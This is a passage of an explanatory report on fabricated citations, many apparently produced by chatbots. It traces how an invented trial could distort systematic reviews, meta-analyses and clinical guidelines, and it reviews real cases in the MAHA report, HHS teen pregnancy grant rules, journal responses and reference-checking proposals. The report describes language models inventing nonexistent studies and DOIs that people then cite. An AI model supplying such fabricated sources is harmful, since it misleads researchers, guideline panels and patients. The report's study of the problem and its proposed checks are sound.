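Suppose the panel commissions a systematic review of early walking. The reviewers search PubMed and similar databases and find nothing by Marsh and Oduya from 2023. The invented trial can get onto their list only if one of them checks the narrative review's references for trials that the search missed.

The title sounds relevant, so somebody has to get the full text. If the reference has a PMID, the number leads to a paper on hip replacement. The journal's contents pages for 2023 list no such article, and the librarian can't order a copy. An email to Marsh would establish whether the article exists.

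In a careful review, two people do this work separately. In Baethge and Jergas's review of quotation errors, for example, two raters independently searched the literature, extracted the data and assessed the risk of bias. The invented trial would get through such a process only if both raters recorded results from a paper that neither had seen.

A guideline developer whose team retrieves its sources can find out that the evidence doesn't exist, contrary to Topaz's statement in Columbia Nursing's announcement of the audit that a developer "has no way of knowing."

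The team may not realise that the trial is invented, though. Reviewers regularly fail to obtain real papers, such as old theses or articles in small journals, and they often report only how many they couldn't get. If they count the invented trial among these, it stays out of their own review, but nobody warns the journal, and the next team to read the narrative review has to repeat the search.

Some systematic reviewers skip these steps. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, think responsible reviewers are unlikely to include an invented paper, because they take references from indexes and journal websites. They are concerned about reviewers who have an AI tool write text and supply citations, and then don't check the citations. They argue that this can amount to fabricating data, because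 the references in a review are part of its findings.

In one hypothetical example, a review of a drug's side effects finds a particular reaction in five of 100 articles, but those five articles don't exist. The false references distort the result even without invented death counts or group sizes, because the reviewer is only counting articles. Guidelines are most vulnerable to this when a side effect is rare, because the evidence may be just a few case reports. If there is only one real report, an invented one doubles the count.

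### Results copied from an earlier review

The invented trial is harder to stop once its results are in another review's table. Suppose an earlier systematic review of early walking, written carelessly with AI help, lists the number of patients and the outcomes for four trials, including the invented one by Marsh and Oduya. A team updating that review may search only for newer trials and keep the old rows. Umbrella reviews, which summarise other systematic reviews, often take their data from those reviews by design.

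Neither team needs to read the original trial reports to get a pooled result. Xu and colleagues reproduced nearly all of their meta-analyses from data copied from reviews.

A second person checking the numbers against the same table would catch typing errors but not the invented trial. Someone assessing the trials for bias from scratch would notice it because they need the full reports, but someone copying existing bias ratings would not. After that, the panel depends on a member or peer reviewer who knows the field well enough to question a trial they have never heard of.

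However, this route is open only if a person or a model has invented results as well as a reference.

In the Columbia Nursing announcement, Topaz says that some false citations already appear in systematic reviews. This is the closest anyone on the team has come to reporting such a case. He could mean that the reviews cite the invented papers themselves, or that they cite the paper he had just mentioned, in which 18 of 30 references were false. He also does not say whether the reviews pooled any results under the invented titles or only mentioned them in the text. If he meant pooled results, this would be the most important finding of the audit, and the announcement would probably have named the reviews.

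Some affected papers may hardly be cited. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that the Lancet letter cites one of the affected papers, and that nobody had cited that paper before.

### One invented trial in a pooled result

Suppose the copied table does include results for Marsh and Oduya, and that the other three trials in this example are real. For each of those three, the risk ratio is the risk of still being off work after three months among patients who walked early, divided by the same risk among those who didn't. A ratio below 1 therefore favours early walking.

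The simplest way to pool them is a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that all the trials measure the same true effect. The reviewer takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and weights it by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the result is. A standard error of 0.10 gives a weight of 100, while 0.12 gives about 69 and 0.15 about 44. For the three real trials, the average is

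(100 × −0.051 + 69 × 0.020 + 44 × −0.105) ÷ 213 = −0.039.

Converting −0.039 back from a logarithm gives a risk ratio of 0.96.

| Trial | Risk ratio | Standard error of the log | Weight among three | Weight among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trial A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 46.8% | 35.3% |
| Real trial B | 1.02 | 0.12 | 32.5% | 24.5% |
| Real trial C | 0.90 | 0.15 | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Invented trial | 0.60 | 0.12 | none | 24.5% |
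| Pooled result (95% interval) | | | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.10) | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.96) |

The real trials alone show no clear effect. Adding the invented trial makes early walking appear to reduce the risk by 14%, and the confidence interval no longer includes 1.

The change also affects the panel's confidence in the result. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients who don't walk early are still off work after three months. The estimate from the real trials is that early walking would leave 12 fewer patients per 1,000 off work, but the interval runs from 48 fewer to 30 more. With the invented trial included, the estimate is 42 fewer and the interval runs from 72 fewer to 12 fewer. If the panel takes 10 fewer as the smallest worthwhile benefit, it no longer has to lower its certainty for imprecision.

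This calculation is close to the worst case, because the invented result is so different from the others. A reviewer would normally measure the disagreement with I², the share of the variation between trials that chance doesn't explain. It is zero for the three real trials and 75% when the invented one is added. Inconsistency is a reason to lower certainty under GRADE, and a reviewer trying to explain it would look first at Marsh and Oduya.

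Many reviewers would also use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and widens the interval when the results disagree. That model gives a risk ratio of 0.85 with an interval from 0.67 to 1.08, so the apparent benefit is no longer statistically significant. With these three real trials and the usual random-effects formula, one invented trial of this precision could not produce a significant benefit, whatever its risk ratio, because a more extreme result moves the average but also widens the interval by increasing the disagreement. A second invented trial with the same ratio of 0.60 would only just make the result significant.

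The invented trial must also be large. If about 30% of the comparison group are still off work, a standard error of 0.12 requires roughly 480 patients per group, for example with 86 of 478 early walkers and 143 of 478 other patients still off work. Ankle surgeons on the panel would expect to have heard of a trial that large. A trial with 50 patients per group would attract less attention but would barely change the pooled result. If 9 early walkers and 15 other patients were still off work, the trial's ratio would again be 0.60, but the fixed-effect result would only move from 0.96 to 0.95, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.08.

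Invented trials can therefore change a meta-analysis, but those that change it most are the easiest to notice. The risk is greater when only one or two small real trials exist, because a modest invented trial then has much of the weight in the pooled result and reviewers have little to compare it with.

### A background statement that cites the review

The panel could also pick up the invented trial without searching for trials. Guidelines usually explain why a question matters before presenting the evidence. Suppose the panel writes in its introduction that early walking may help patients return to work, and cites the 2026 narrative review.

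The narrative review exists and the panel cites it correctly, so an editor who looked up every title in the guideline's reference list would find that all of them are real. To discover the invented trial, someone would have to open the review, find the sentence about returning to work and look up the reference behind it. Peer reviewers of a guideline have little reason to do that for an introductory remark. Topaz's claim that developers can't know is therefore closest to right here, because they could find out but probably won't.

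Alternatively, a panel member might copy the Marsh and Oduya reference from the review into the guideline without citing the review. The invented title would then appear in the guideline's own reference list, where a title search could expose it.

Authors do copy references this way. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, studied misprints in citations to twelve famous papers. If two authors give the same wrong page number, the later one probably copied the reference from somebody's list instead of taking it from the paper. One of the twelve papers had 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, so the other 151 appear to have been copied.

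In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury use the same kind of evidence to estimate that only about 20% of citing authors read the original. That is probably too low for guideline writers. As Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge, an author can read a paper and still copy its reference from someone else's list. The method also works only for very famous papers, which people may cite from general knowledge. And many authors now import references from a database, which spreads fewer misprints but doesn't show that anyone read the paper.

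Studies of quotation errors give more direct evidence for medicine. Baethge and Jergas's 2025 review found that almost 17% of quotations were inaccurate, which is lower than their 2015 estimate. Resnik and Hosseini note that about half of these involve major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all. Some authors will have read the paper and misunderstood it, so 17% isn't the share of citations to unread papers. But if authors routinely checked their sources, one quotation in twelve would probably not be seriously wrong.

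A false background statement might persuade a panel to treat returning to work as an important outcome, but the panel would still need evidence on early walking before recommending it. At least one public body has already cited a review with bad sources. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* reports that a US federal rule of January 2023, which added uterine cancer to the health conditions related to the World Trade Center, cites a review with at least five paper-mill articles among its references. The citation doesn't show that the rule depended on any of those articles.

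### Citing an affected paper and relying on its false reference

The Lancet audit's rates make it possible to calculate how often guidelines would cite papers that contain false references. If a share p of papers are affected, and a guideline cites 200 papers that are independent of one another, the chance that it cites at least one affected paper is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰.

This is about 7% at the 2023 rate of one paper in 2,828, and about 51% at the early 2026 rate of one in 277.

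The 51% applies only to a guideline whose 200 sources all come from early 2026. Real guidelines cite papers from many years, most of them still from before the rise. If 20 of the 200 papers date from early 2026, the chance that at least one of those 20 is affected is about 7%. Affected papers also cluster by author and journal, so for the same average rate, fewer guidelines cite an affected paper but some cite several.

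A guideline can cite a paper that contains a false reference without relying on that reference. Suppose the guideline cites real trial A for its finding that early walking made little difference, and the introduction to trial A's report contains an invented reference on how common ankle fractures are. The guideline counts as exposed, but the patients in trial A were real and the trial's result doesn't depend on the invented reference.

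A narrative review has no patient data of its own, so its claims depend much more on its references. The false reference still matters to the panel only if the panel uses the statement that reference supports. In the Lancet count, one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated over the whole period, and the figures for early 2026 work out to roughly one in 6,900.

Suppose, generously, that each of the guideline's 200 citations repeats a statement that depends on one randomly chosen reference in the cited paper. The chance that at least one of those references is false is then about 0.8% at the average rate and 3% at the early 2026 rate, compared with the 51% chance of citing an affected paper.

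Both percentages would be far higher if Zhao and colleagues are right in estimating that 0.27% of references are false. Nearly every guideline with 200 recent sources would then cite an affected paper, and each would have about a 42% chance of repeating at least one statement backed by a false reference. The 42% still depends on the assumption that every citation repeats a statement the cited paper took from other work, but many guideline citations use a study's own results. The calculation can't give a real rate for guidelines, but at either rate of false references, many more guidelines would cite an affected paper than would rely on its false reference.

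A statement with a fabricated reference can still be true. An author may know from practice that patients who walk early go back to work sooner, and may ask a chatbot for a source only because the journal requires one. Topaz and his coauthors write, in a passage that CIDRAP quotes, that when a reference points to a nonexistent study, "the evidence they claim to support is fictional". That is true of the cited study, but there may be good evidence for the statement elsewhere. Topaz was more careful when he told CBS News that with a fabricated citation you don't know whether the fact is accurate.

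There is still good reason to distrust an affected paper as a whole. Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article, who reviews manuscripts, argued that a fabricated citation proves the authors neither read the cited material nor wrote the paper themselves. That goes too far for one bad entry in a list of 60, which may be a careless mistake. But it is about right for a paper in which 18 of 30 checked references are invented, and a guideline panel should not rely on anything in such a paper without checking it elsewhere.

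### A recommendation based on expert agreement

Finally, suppose the panel finds too little evidence on early walking and decides by vote. Its members draw on their experience with patients, their training and their reading, which for some includes the 2026 narrative review. They don't have to record their reasons. The invented trial could therefore influence the recommendation even if the guideline cites neither the trial nor the review, and checking the guideline's references wouldn't reveal that influence.

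The invented trial would usually make no difference, but it could matter in a close vote. If a panel of twelve requires 75% agreement, a recommendation needs nine votes, so one member who half-remembers "a trial that found 40%" could decide the result.

The panel's best protection is its members' knowledge of the field. One of them may be Marsh or Oduya, or may have worked with them. The authors' names make an invented reference look convincing to outsiders, but they can help the ankle surgeons on the panel recognize it as fake. Many panels also send drafts to outside specialists for comment. Panels on rare or new subjects have fewer people who would know that a trial didn't exist.

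*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that tested how well doctors recognise false research from the text alone. Researchers asked 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals to judge four abstracts each, all written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations.

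The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they read (78%) and on 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). They gave the two groups similar scores for accuracy, 3.15 and 2.88 on average. The false abstracts were as well written as the accurate ones, so grammar didn't help the doctors tell them apart.

Yesil concludes that doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. The gap was 20 percentage points, which is larger than "almost as often" suggests, but 80 judgements are too few to be sure it is real. The doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one (likelihood ratio 1.35, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.85). The low end of that range would mean they couldn't tell the difference at all, and the high end would mean they did moderately well.

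The doctors also read only a single abstract before reporting what they would do, whereas members of a guideline panel have time to obtain the full paper and can debate it with colleagues. *Confidence without consensus*, a related study that tested whether eight urologists could tell who had written an abstract, reports that they correctly identified AI-written abstracts 49.3% of the time. Those abstracts described real studies, so the result doesn't show whether urologists can spot false findings, but it does suggest that they can't rely on writing style as a warning.

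The German study applies only partly to the Marsh and Oduya case, because a fabricated reference normally comes without an abstract. The panel member who read the narrative review saw one sentence and a reference. Without methods to criticise, a reader has less reason to believe the claim but also fewer chances to notice a mistake.

### From the recommendation to a patient

Suppose the panel still recommends early walking because of the invented trial. This affects patients only if surgeons change their advice, and many may already tell patients to walk early or may ignore the guideline. If the real trials are right, early walking does little for return to work, and any harm to patients would come from pain, wound problems or missed alternatives.

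To observe harm, researchers would need to find a guideline whose recommendation changed because of a false reference, which the panel's minutes or evidence tables could show. They would also need prescribing or hospital data from before and after the change. Topaz's team did not collect either kind of evidence.

An invented trial can also affect a patient's treatment without being cited in a guideline. The neurocritical care test was about specialists who ask a language model for evidence while deciding on treatment, and the German doctors were judging the kind of text such a model produces. When a doctor acts on an invented trial in a chatbot's answer, there is no librarian, second reviewer or panel to ask for the paper first.

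## Guidance and policy documents found citing nonexistent studies

In the research literature on faulty citations and in news coverage up to early December 2026, nobody appears to have named a clinical guideline, a consensus statement or a systematic review behind one that cites a nonexistent study. Topaz's warning to CBS News was a prediction, but he has also said that his team, in further analysis, is already finding false references in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. If so, this would be the first direct evidence that fabricated references reach guidelines. But until the team names the guidelines and reports what each false reference supported, nobody else can tell whether a recommendation depends on one.

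### Few people have looked

The lack of a named case is weak evidence that guidelines are free of fabricated citations. Besançon and colleagues searched guidelines only for retracted papers, which can't detect citations to studies that never existed. Neither of the two large audits gave separate figures for guidelines. Topaz's team could start by checking whether PubMed labels any of the 2,810 affected papers they found as practice guidelines.

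Even a thorough search might not yet have found many guidelines that cite nonexistent studies. At the Lancet audit's average rate, about one guideline in 900 would contain a fabricated reference with a PMID. Guidelines also often take a year or two to write, so many of those published in 2026 rely on literature searches done before fabricated references became common.

The nearest known case involves the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. Before the committee's June 2025 meeting, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention posted slides for a talk on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some flu vaccines. One slide cited a 2008 animal study on the preservative's long-term effects in the brain and credited it to Robert Berman of the University of California, Davis. Berman told Reuters he had published no such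 study. He had coauthored a paper with a similar title in another journal, but it didn't find the harm the slide described.

The agency posted a new version of the committee's slides without the false reference, and that week the committee voted to recommend only flu vaccines without thimerosal. The reference probably didn't decide the vote, since Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had campaigned against thimerosal for years and had replaced all the committee's members earlier that month.

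### Why policy documents are a different case

The two best-documented examples are US government policy documents, so they offer limited evidence about clinical guidelines. Neither came from a panel that commissioned systematic reviews and rated the evidence under GRADE, and neither tells doctors how to treat a patient. Nobody has shown that their false references came from review articles, the route Topaz warned about. The drafters may have taken the references straight from a chatbot.

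Both documents also had readers with a strong motive to check the sources. Reporters examined one, and lawyers suing the government examined the other. A guideline on ankle surgery rarely gets such scrutiny, so false references in policy documents are more likely to become public, even if they are no more common than in clinical guidelines.

### The Make America Healthy Again report

On 22 May 2025, a presidential commission chaired by Kennedy published the Make America Healthy Again report, an assessment of chronic disease in American children with more than 500 references. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the cited works didn't seem to exist. Its reporters had looked up the references and contacted researchers named as authors.

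The commission credited Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, with a paper on teenagers' mental health and substance use during the pandemic. Keyes does study these subjects, but she told NOTUS that she hadn't written the paper. The commission also credited Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist in Texas, with an article on overprescribing oral steroids for asthma, and he said he hadn't written it either. It cited two more nonexistent papers to support a passage on drug advertising and the use of psychiatric medicines in children.

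Other references led to real studies that didn't support the text. The commission cited work by the sleep researcher Mariana Figueiro as evidence that screens disturb children's sleep. Figueiro said that her study had involved college students and hadn't measured sleep, and that the reference gave the wrong journal. Checking only that the study existed would have missed the more important problem, that it didn't support the claim.

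The Washington Post found that web addresses in some of the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to its citations. The marker shows that at least some sources came through a chatbot, but not that the chatbot invented those seven papers. The Lancet audit has no evidence this direct for any individual paper.

Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, attributed the problems to "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The government replaced the online report the same day with a version that omitted the seven references. An HHS spokesman said that minor citation and formatting errors had been corrected and that the report's substance was unchanged.

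Formatting errors can't explain a citation to a paper that its supposed author never wrote. The government removed seven studies without changing its conclusions, which suggests that the conclusions had other support or never depended on those studies. Either way, the false references probably had little influence on the policy. The commission published its strategy in September 2025, and nobody has traced any of its proposals to the seven papers.

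### The teen pregnancy prevention grants

HealthDay (2026), reporting on a court ruling about grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, noted that federal health policy had relied on suspected AI-generated citations before. In the grants case, the false references supported a condition for receiving public money.

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for the 2026 fiscal year. By law, three-quarters of the grant money, known as Tier 1, is for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new approaches. On 23 June 2026, HHS published new rules requiring applicants to both tiers to teach "body literacy", meaning knowledge of how a healthy body works.

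The Tier 1 rules, HHS's *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), make the case for body literacy in a background section with five footnotes:

| Claim | Works cited in support |
|---|---|
| Many young women don't understand how their bodies work, which limits their decisions about sex and prevention | A paper on unintended pregnancy and a paper on fertility knowledge, both dated 2012 |
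| Adolescents who learn body literacy make healthier decisions | A 2011 paper on people with overlapping sexual relationships |
| Girls who learn body literacy are much more likely to remain abstinent | A 2004 programme evaluation and a 2012 review of fertility awareness as a way to avoid pregnancy |
| Learning, motivation, skills and surroundings help people change their lifestyles | A 2009 definition of health promotion |

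Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued HHS, tried to find the cited articles and described the results in a sworn declaration. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) quotes her count, which covers the rules for both tiers. Of seven articles, two, which the quotation doesn't identify, "appear to be completely made up". Three others were not in the journals named, but their titles were similar to those of articles in other journals.

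Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis on a little-known accountability site, adds that the real articles didn't support the claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions. Another reviewed fertility awareness methods of family planning, which people use to avoid pregnancy while having sex, so it is a poor source for a claim about abstinence. A reader could have noticed that mismatch from the title in the footnote alone.

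Crosscheck also writes that five of the footnotes "were not real", which overstates Talmor's finding. Of the seven references, two were fabricated and three had reference errors. At least two of those three were also unsupported citations. A search that tolerates small differences in titles might match the three with errors to real papers and pass them.

### What the court decided

On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper barred HHS from applying its new policy until the case is decided (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. The order isn't a final judgment, and Cooper noted that he was working quickly and without the agency's full records.

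Cooper found that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a government decision made without adequate reasons. His 61-page opinion covers the missing studies in one sentence and a quotation from Talmor. He wrote that the studies seemed either not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. This was an inference from the pattern of errors, and he made no finding about who wrote the footnotes or with what software.

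His other reasons would very probably have been enough without the false references:

- HHS hadn't defined several of its conditions, such as a ban on "normalizing" sexual activity among minors, so applicants couldn't know how to comply.
- HHS had made abstinence education compulsory without giving evidence for it, although Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for such programmes.
- HHS had departed sharply from its 2023 rules without acknowledging or explaining the change.

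On body literacy, Cooper relied mainly on the lack of any tested programme. A staff member of one of the plaintiff organisations had stated in a declaration that no existing curriculum centred on body literacy and met the other conditions, so applicants had no proven programme to repeat. HHS hadn't disputed the statement. Cooper also cited HHS's admission of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". At one point he overstated this as an admission that evidence was nearly absent, but a subject can lack teaching standards and still have research behind it. The undisputed statement about curricula supports his conclusion better.

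HHS did little to defend the policy's merits. Its lawyers told the court that the short timetable didn't allow a full discussion. At the hearing, they said that not all teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper answered that the published rules had no such exception. According to Education Week (2026), the lawyers also called the lawsuit premature because HHS hadn't chosen any recipients yet. The department didn't immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment on the ruling.

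### Did the false references change the policy?

Crosscheck argues, and is partly right, that the fabrications were exactly where the law demanded evidence and none was available. Tier 1 does require proof that a programme works, and a reader who trusted the footnotes would have thought there was some for body literacy. But the Tier 2 rules, for which the law doesn't require proof, have much the same footnotes. The footnotes are also in the background section, while the formal test of whether a programme is effective enough for Tier 1 is in an appendix.

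The order of events suggests that HHS took its position first and that somebody then looked for studies to support it. The department had already mentioned body literacy in a July 2025 notice to grant holders, which another judge struck down that October. Topaz is concerned about the opposite sequence, in which a panel reads the evidence in good faith and an invented study changes its decision.

The invented studies didn't cause the harm to the programmes either; the department's priorities did. Three days after publishing the new rules, HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). In the cancellation letters, HHS said that some teaching materials normalised sexual activity and weren't appropriate for the pupils' age. King County in Washington state told the court that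 three years of research on a new prevention programme would be largely wasted.

Cooper didn't restore the cancelled grants. He thought claims over them might belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government, and that HHS might never recover money paid out by mistake.

### After the ruling

Crosscheck found no notice of appeal in the court's records as of 1 September. The injunction had stopped HHS from awarding money under the new rules, but the old grants remained cancelled, so little money was paid out. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported in late September that HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million with less than a week left in the fiscal year. Ninety-two members of Congress signed a letter urging the department to spend the rest. Bridgercare, a Montana organisation that had taught in 21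 counties, expected to lay off staff.

On 17 October, *$86m in teen pregnancy prevention funds diverted to Trump-linked contractor* (Simmons-Duffin and Simon, 2026) reported that $86 million meant for local organisations was going to a single large contractor with ties to the Trump administration. Hennepin County in Minnesota is one of the plaintiffs contesting the award. Its lawyers allege that HHS acted illegally, out of public view and with unusual haste, according to *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

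## Checking references before publication and correcting papers afterwards

When Topaz and his coauthors did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references, according to Columbia Nursing. Only about 45 had a correction, a retraction or any other response.

Many publishers probably didn't know about the problem yet, because most of the papers were new. If PubMed Central added papers at a steady pace, then by the audit's yearly rates, about three-quarters of the affected papers had appeared since January 2025. Those papers were at most 14 months old, whereas the retracted trials in the BMJ study had been in print for a median of 21 months. A count in late 2027 would be a fairer test of publishers.

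Better language models won't reduce this backlog. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### The DARU article

A journal can also know about a false reference and leave it in place. On 13 November 2025, the DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences published an article criticising websites where readers comment on published research, especially PubPeer. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reported that five of the article's 17 references didn't seem to exist. One credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 article in Nature that he never wrote. Three other references had a wrong link or a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles.

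PubPeer users noticed the references almost at once. Within a week the journal added a note saying that its editor-in-chief knew of concerns and that action would follow an investigation. The editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the article's last author. He told Retraction Watch that he had been blind to the submission process and that the journal was trying to find out what went wrong. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal for Tehran University of Medical Sciences, called the case complex and said an outside party owns the journal. On 4 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reported that the article still hadn't been updated.

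Abdollahi also said that the last two authors to edit the article had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, which had caused problems. The Decoder notes that CiteAudit, an open-source citation checker, has shown that commercial language models are bad at catching their own reference problems. The journal's two programs for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text had found nothing wrong with the article.

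Clinical guidelines are unlikely to rely on an opinion piece about PubPeer, and few journals have to investigate their own editor. Other journals have acted faster. In January 2026, Cabanac reported the dental journal's false reference to his work, and the journal corrected it in March. Disability Studies Quarterly retracted an article with false references, and the journal's editor wrote to all six scholars it had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praised the editor in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) but suspected that "most hallucinated citations are never discovered".

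Even without a conflict of interest, investigations can take a long time. Howard Bauchner, a former editor of JAMA, blames authors who don't reply, dispute the allegation or keep asking for extensions, according to Boston University, where he works. He adds that journals don't routinely set deadlines and sometimes can't find out who handles research integrity at an author's institution.

### Four recommendations

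Topaz and colleagues made four recommendations in their letter:

- Publishers should check references automatically before peer review.
- Indexing services such as PubMed should add information about a paper's reference problems to its record.
- Publishers should screen papers already in print, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on fabricated references.
- Research integrity databases should give fabricated references their own category, so that people can track them.

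Topaz told 林 that checking references before publication is the most urgent measure. He considers the technology ready, but publishers would have to spend money and change long-established procedures. He thinks correcting papers already in print is the hardest measure, because screening millions of them would be expensive, no institution is willing to take full responsibility, and researchers gain little from correcting old work.

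The second recommendation would help guideline writers most directly, because they could see a warning in the PubMed record before citing a review. But they would have to check the record, and many review authors already miss public retractions.

Topaz most fears a vicious circle in which new papers cite the affected ones and AI companies train new models on them, so that the models spread the same false references further. New papers could plausibly spread the false references, since authors do copy references from one another. There is little sign so far that models do the same, as the 26 models in his team's experiment almost never reproduced the false references already in print.

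### What journals do with a suspect manuscript

The Lancet's journals now reject a manuscript over inappropriate "hallucinated" references, even after accepting it. Sabine Kleinert, who leads their research integrity work, described the policy to 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. The editors tell the authors why the practice is wrong. If the problem is widespread, they may also contact the authors' institution and suggest better training in the use of AI.

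According to Kleinert, software screens each submission for duplicated content and for references that it can't find in databases. Editors make further checks during assessment and look up any reference that seems doubtful. But she said current tools can't always identify highly realistic AI-generated references.

A strict database search should catch every nonexistent paper, but it would also reject thousands of real references with small mistakes. The tools therefore have to accept near matches, and a false title made of a field's usual words may be close enough to a real one to pass. Some checks test only whether the identifier works. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article about the audit proposed that journals require a permanent link for every reference and treat any broken link as a sign of fabrication. That check would have missed a reference in the DARU article, which credited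 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis with a nonexistent paper and gave a working DOI that leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips. To catch this, the software has to compare the title in the reference with the title in the record, as the Lancet audit did.

Other publishers respond differently when they find a false reference in a submission:

| Publisher or journal | Response to false references in a submission |
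|---|---|
| The Lancet's journals | Reject, even after acceptance |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author; usually rejects if the references make up more than a small proportion or undermine the manuscript |
| Sage | May reject, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
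| Review of International Political Economy | Rejects, and bars the authors from resubmitting the work |

Naddaf and Quill are the sources for most of these policies. The policies differ enough that a review rejected by one journal could pass at another after a quick revision. The last journal in the table is stricter than the general policy of its own publisher, Taylor & Francis. Kleinert wants publishers to agree on common principles and improve the detection tools together.

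All these policies depend on somebody finding the false reference. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, told Retraction Watch that it was still exploring options for screening references across all its journals. Frontiers, another open-access publisher, has built a tool that flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. Its head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that not all of the flagged problems turn out to be real.

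The largest screening they describe was for ICLR 2026, an AI conference. The company GPTZero checked more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, for people to check. At five minutes each, checking the flagged citations would take 750 hours. A conference can spread this work over many volunteers once a year, but a journal has to do it continuously. Topaz is right that publishers could start now, but they would need staff as well as software.

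### A three-layer check

Jung and colleagues propose a procedure for journals on the digestive system and liver. It assigns each of the three questions described earlier to a particular person and stage.

| Layer | What software can do | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the work exist? | Most of the check if the reference has an identifier, less if it doesn't | Editorial office | On submission, before peer review |
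| 2. Are its details right? | Most of the check if the database record is complete | Editorial office or copyeditor, with the author's help | On submission, and again during copyediting if necessary |
| 3. Does it support the claim? | Point out likely mismatches | Handling editor and peer reviewers, with a specialist if needed | During editorial assessment and peer review |

An editor who finds a wrong year in the second layer corrects it. In the third layer, the author may have to weaken the claim or find better evidence. Jung and colleagues want the response to depend on how often the errors occur, how much they matter and whether they look deliberate, so that one careless entry doesn't lead to the same investigation as a list full of fabricated citations.

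The first two checks need to run together. The false Ioannidis reference could pass the first if the software tested only the DOI, but it would fail the second because nothing else in the record matched.

The third layer takes by far the most work. Someone has to check whether the cited paper studied the same kind of patients, treatment and outcome as the claim, whether the result pointed in the same direction, and whether it was as strong as the author suggests. No journal could do this for every reference in a long review. Jung and colleagues would start with the claims that could affect treatment. In their field, these include claims about how often to repeat a surveillance examination, when to offer a liver transplant and which treatment to choose for a digestive cancer.

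This is a sensible order of priorities, and it would suit guideline panels as well as journals. But nobody has tried the procedure. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how accurate it would be, how much work it would create, how many genuine references it would flag, or whether it would change editors' decisions. The evidence for the procedure is also thin. Their search found 19 publications, seven of which were editorials, comments and similar pieces without original data.

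### Why a failed search doesn't prove fabrication

Jung and colleagues advise following a failed search with a manual check, and this applies even to well-indexed papers. Naddaf and Quill found that some tools couldn't recognise a reference because of how the journal had formatted it. The database's record of a paper may also differ from the publisher's page, or the reference may have no DOI to search for.

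For example, a commenter on Retraction Watch's article tried the Google Scholar links on The Lancet's website for the Lancet letter's own ten references, and two returned no results. Badly constructed links are a far more likely explanation than invented sources.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models that answered questions about orthodontic treatment, shows how much the hallucination rate depends on how researchers count citations they can't assess. Of 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination if every such citation counted as one. Under a stricter rule for citations, the number fell to 371 (74.2%). The other 78 answers had counted as hallucinated only because the researchers couldn't tell whether a citation was real.

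Failed searches for a DOI were much more reliable. The researchers manually checked all 143 DOIs in the answers that had no verified citation, and none were registered. An unregistered DOI is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with a reference, but it doesn't prove that the paper doesn't exist, because a chatbot can attach an invented DOI to a real paper.

An editor can often find out whether a cited paper exists by asking the author for a copy. Authors who have read it should be able to send one, or at least say where they found it.

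### Is an invented citation research misconduct?

Resnik and Hosseini argue that using AI-fabricated citations can be research misconduct under US federal rules. Those rules define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. To find misconduct, an institution must also show, on the balance of the evidence, that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

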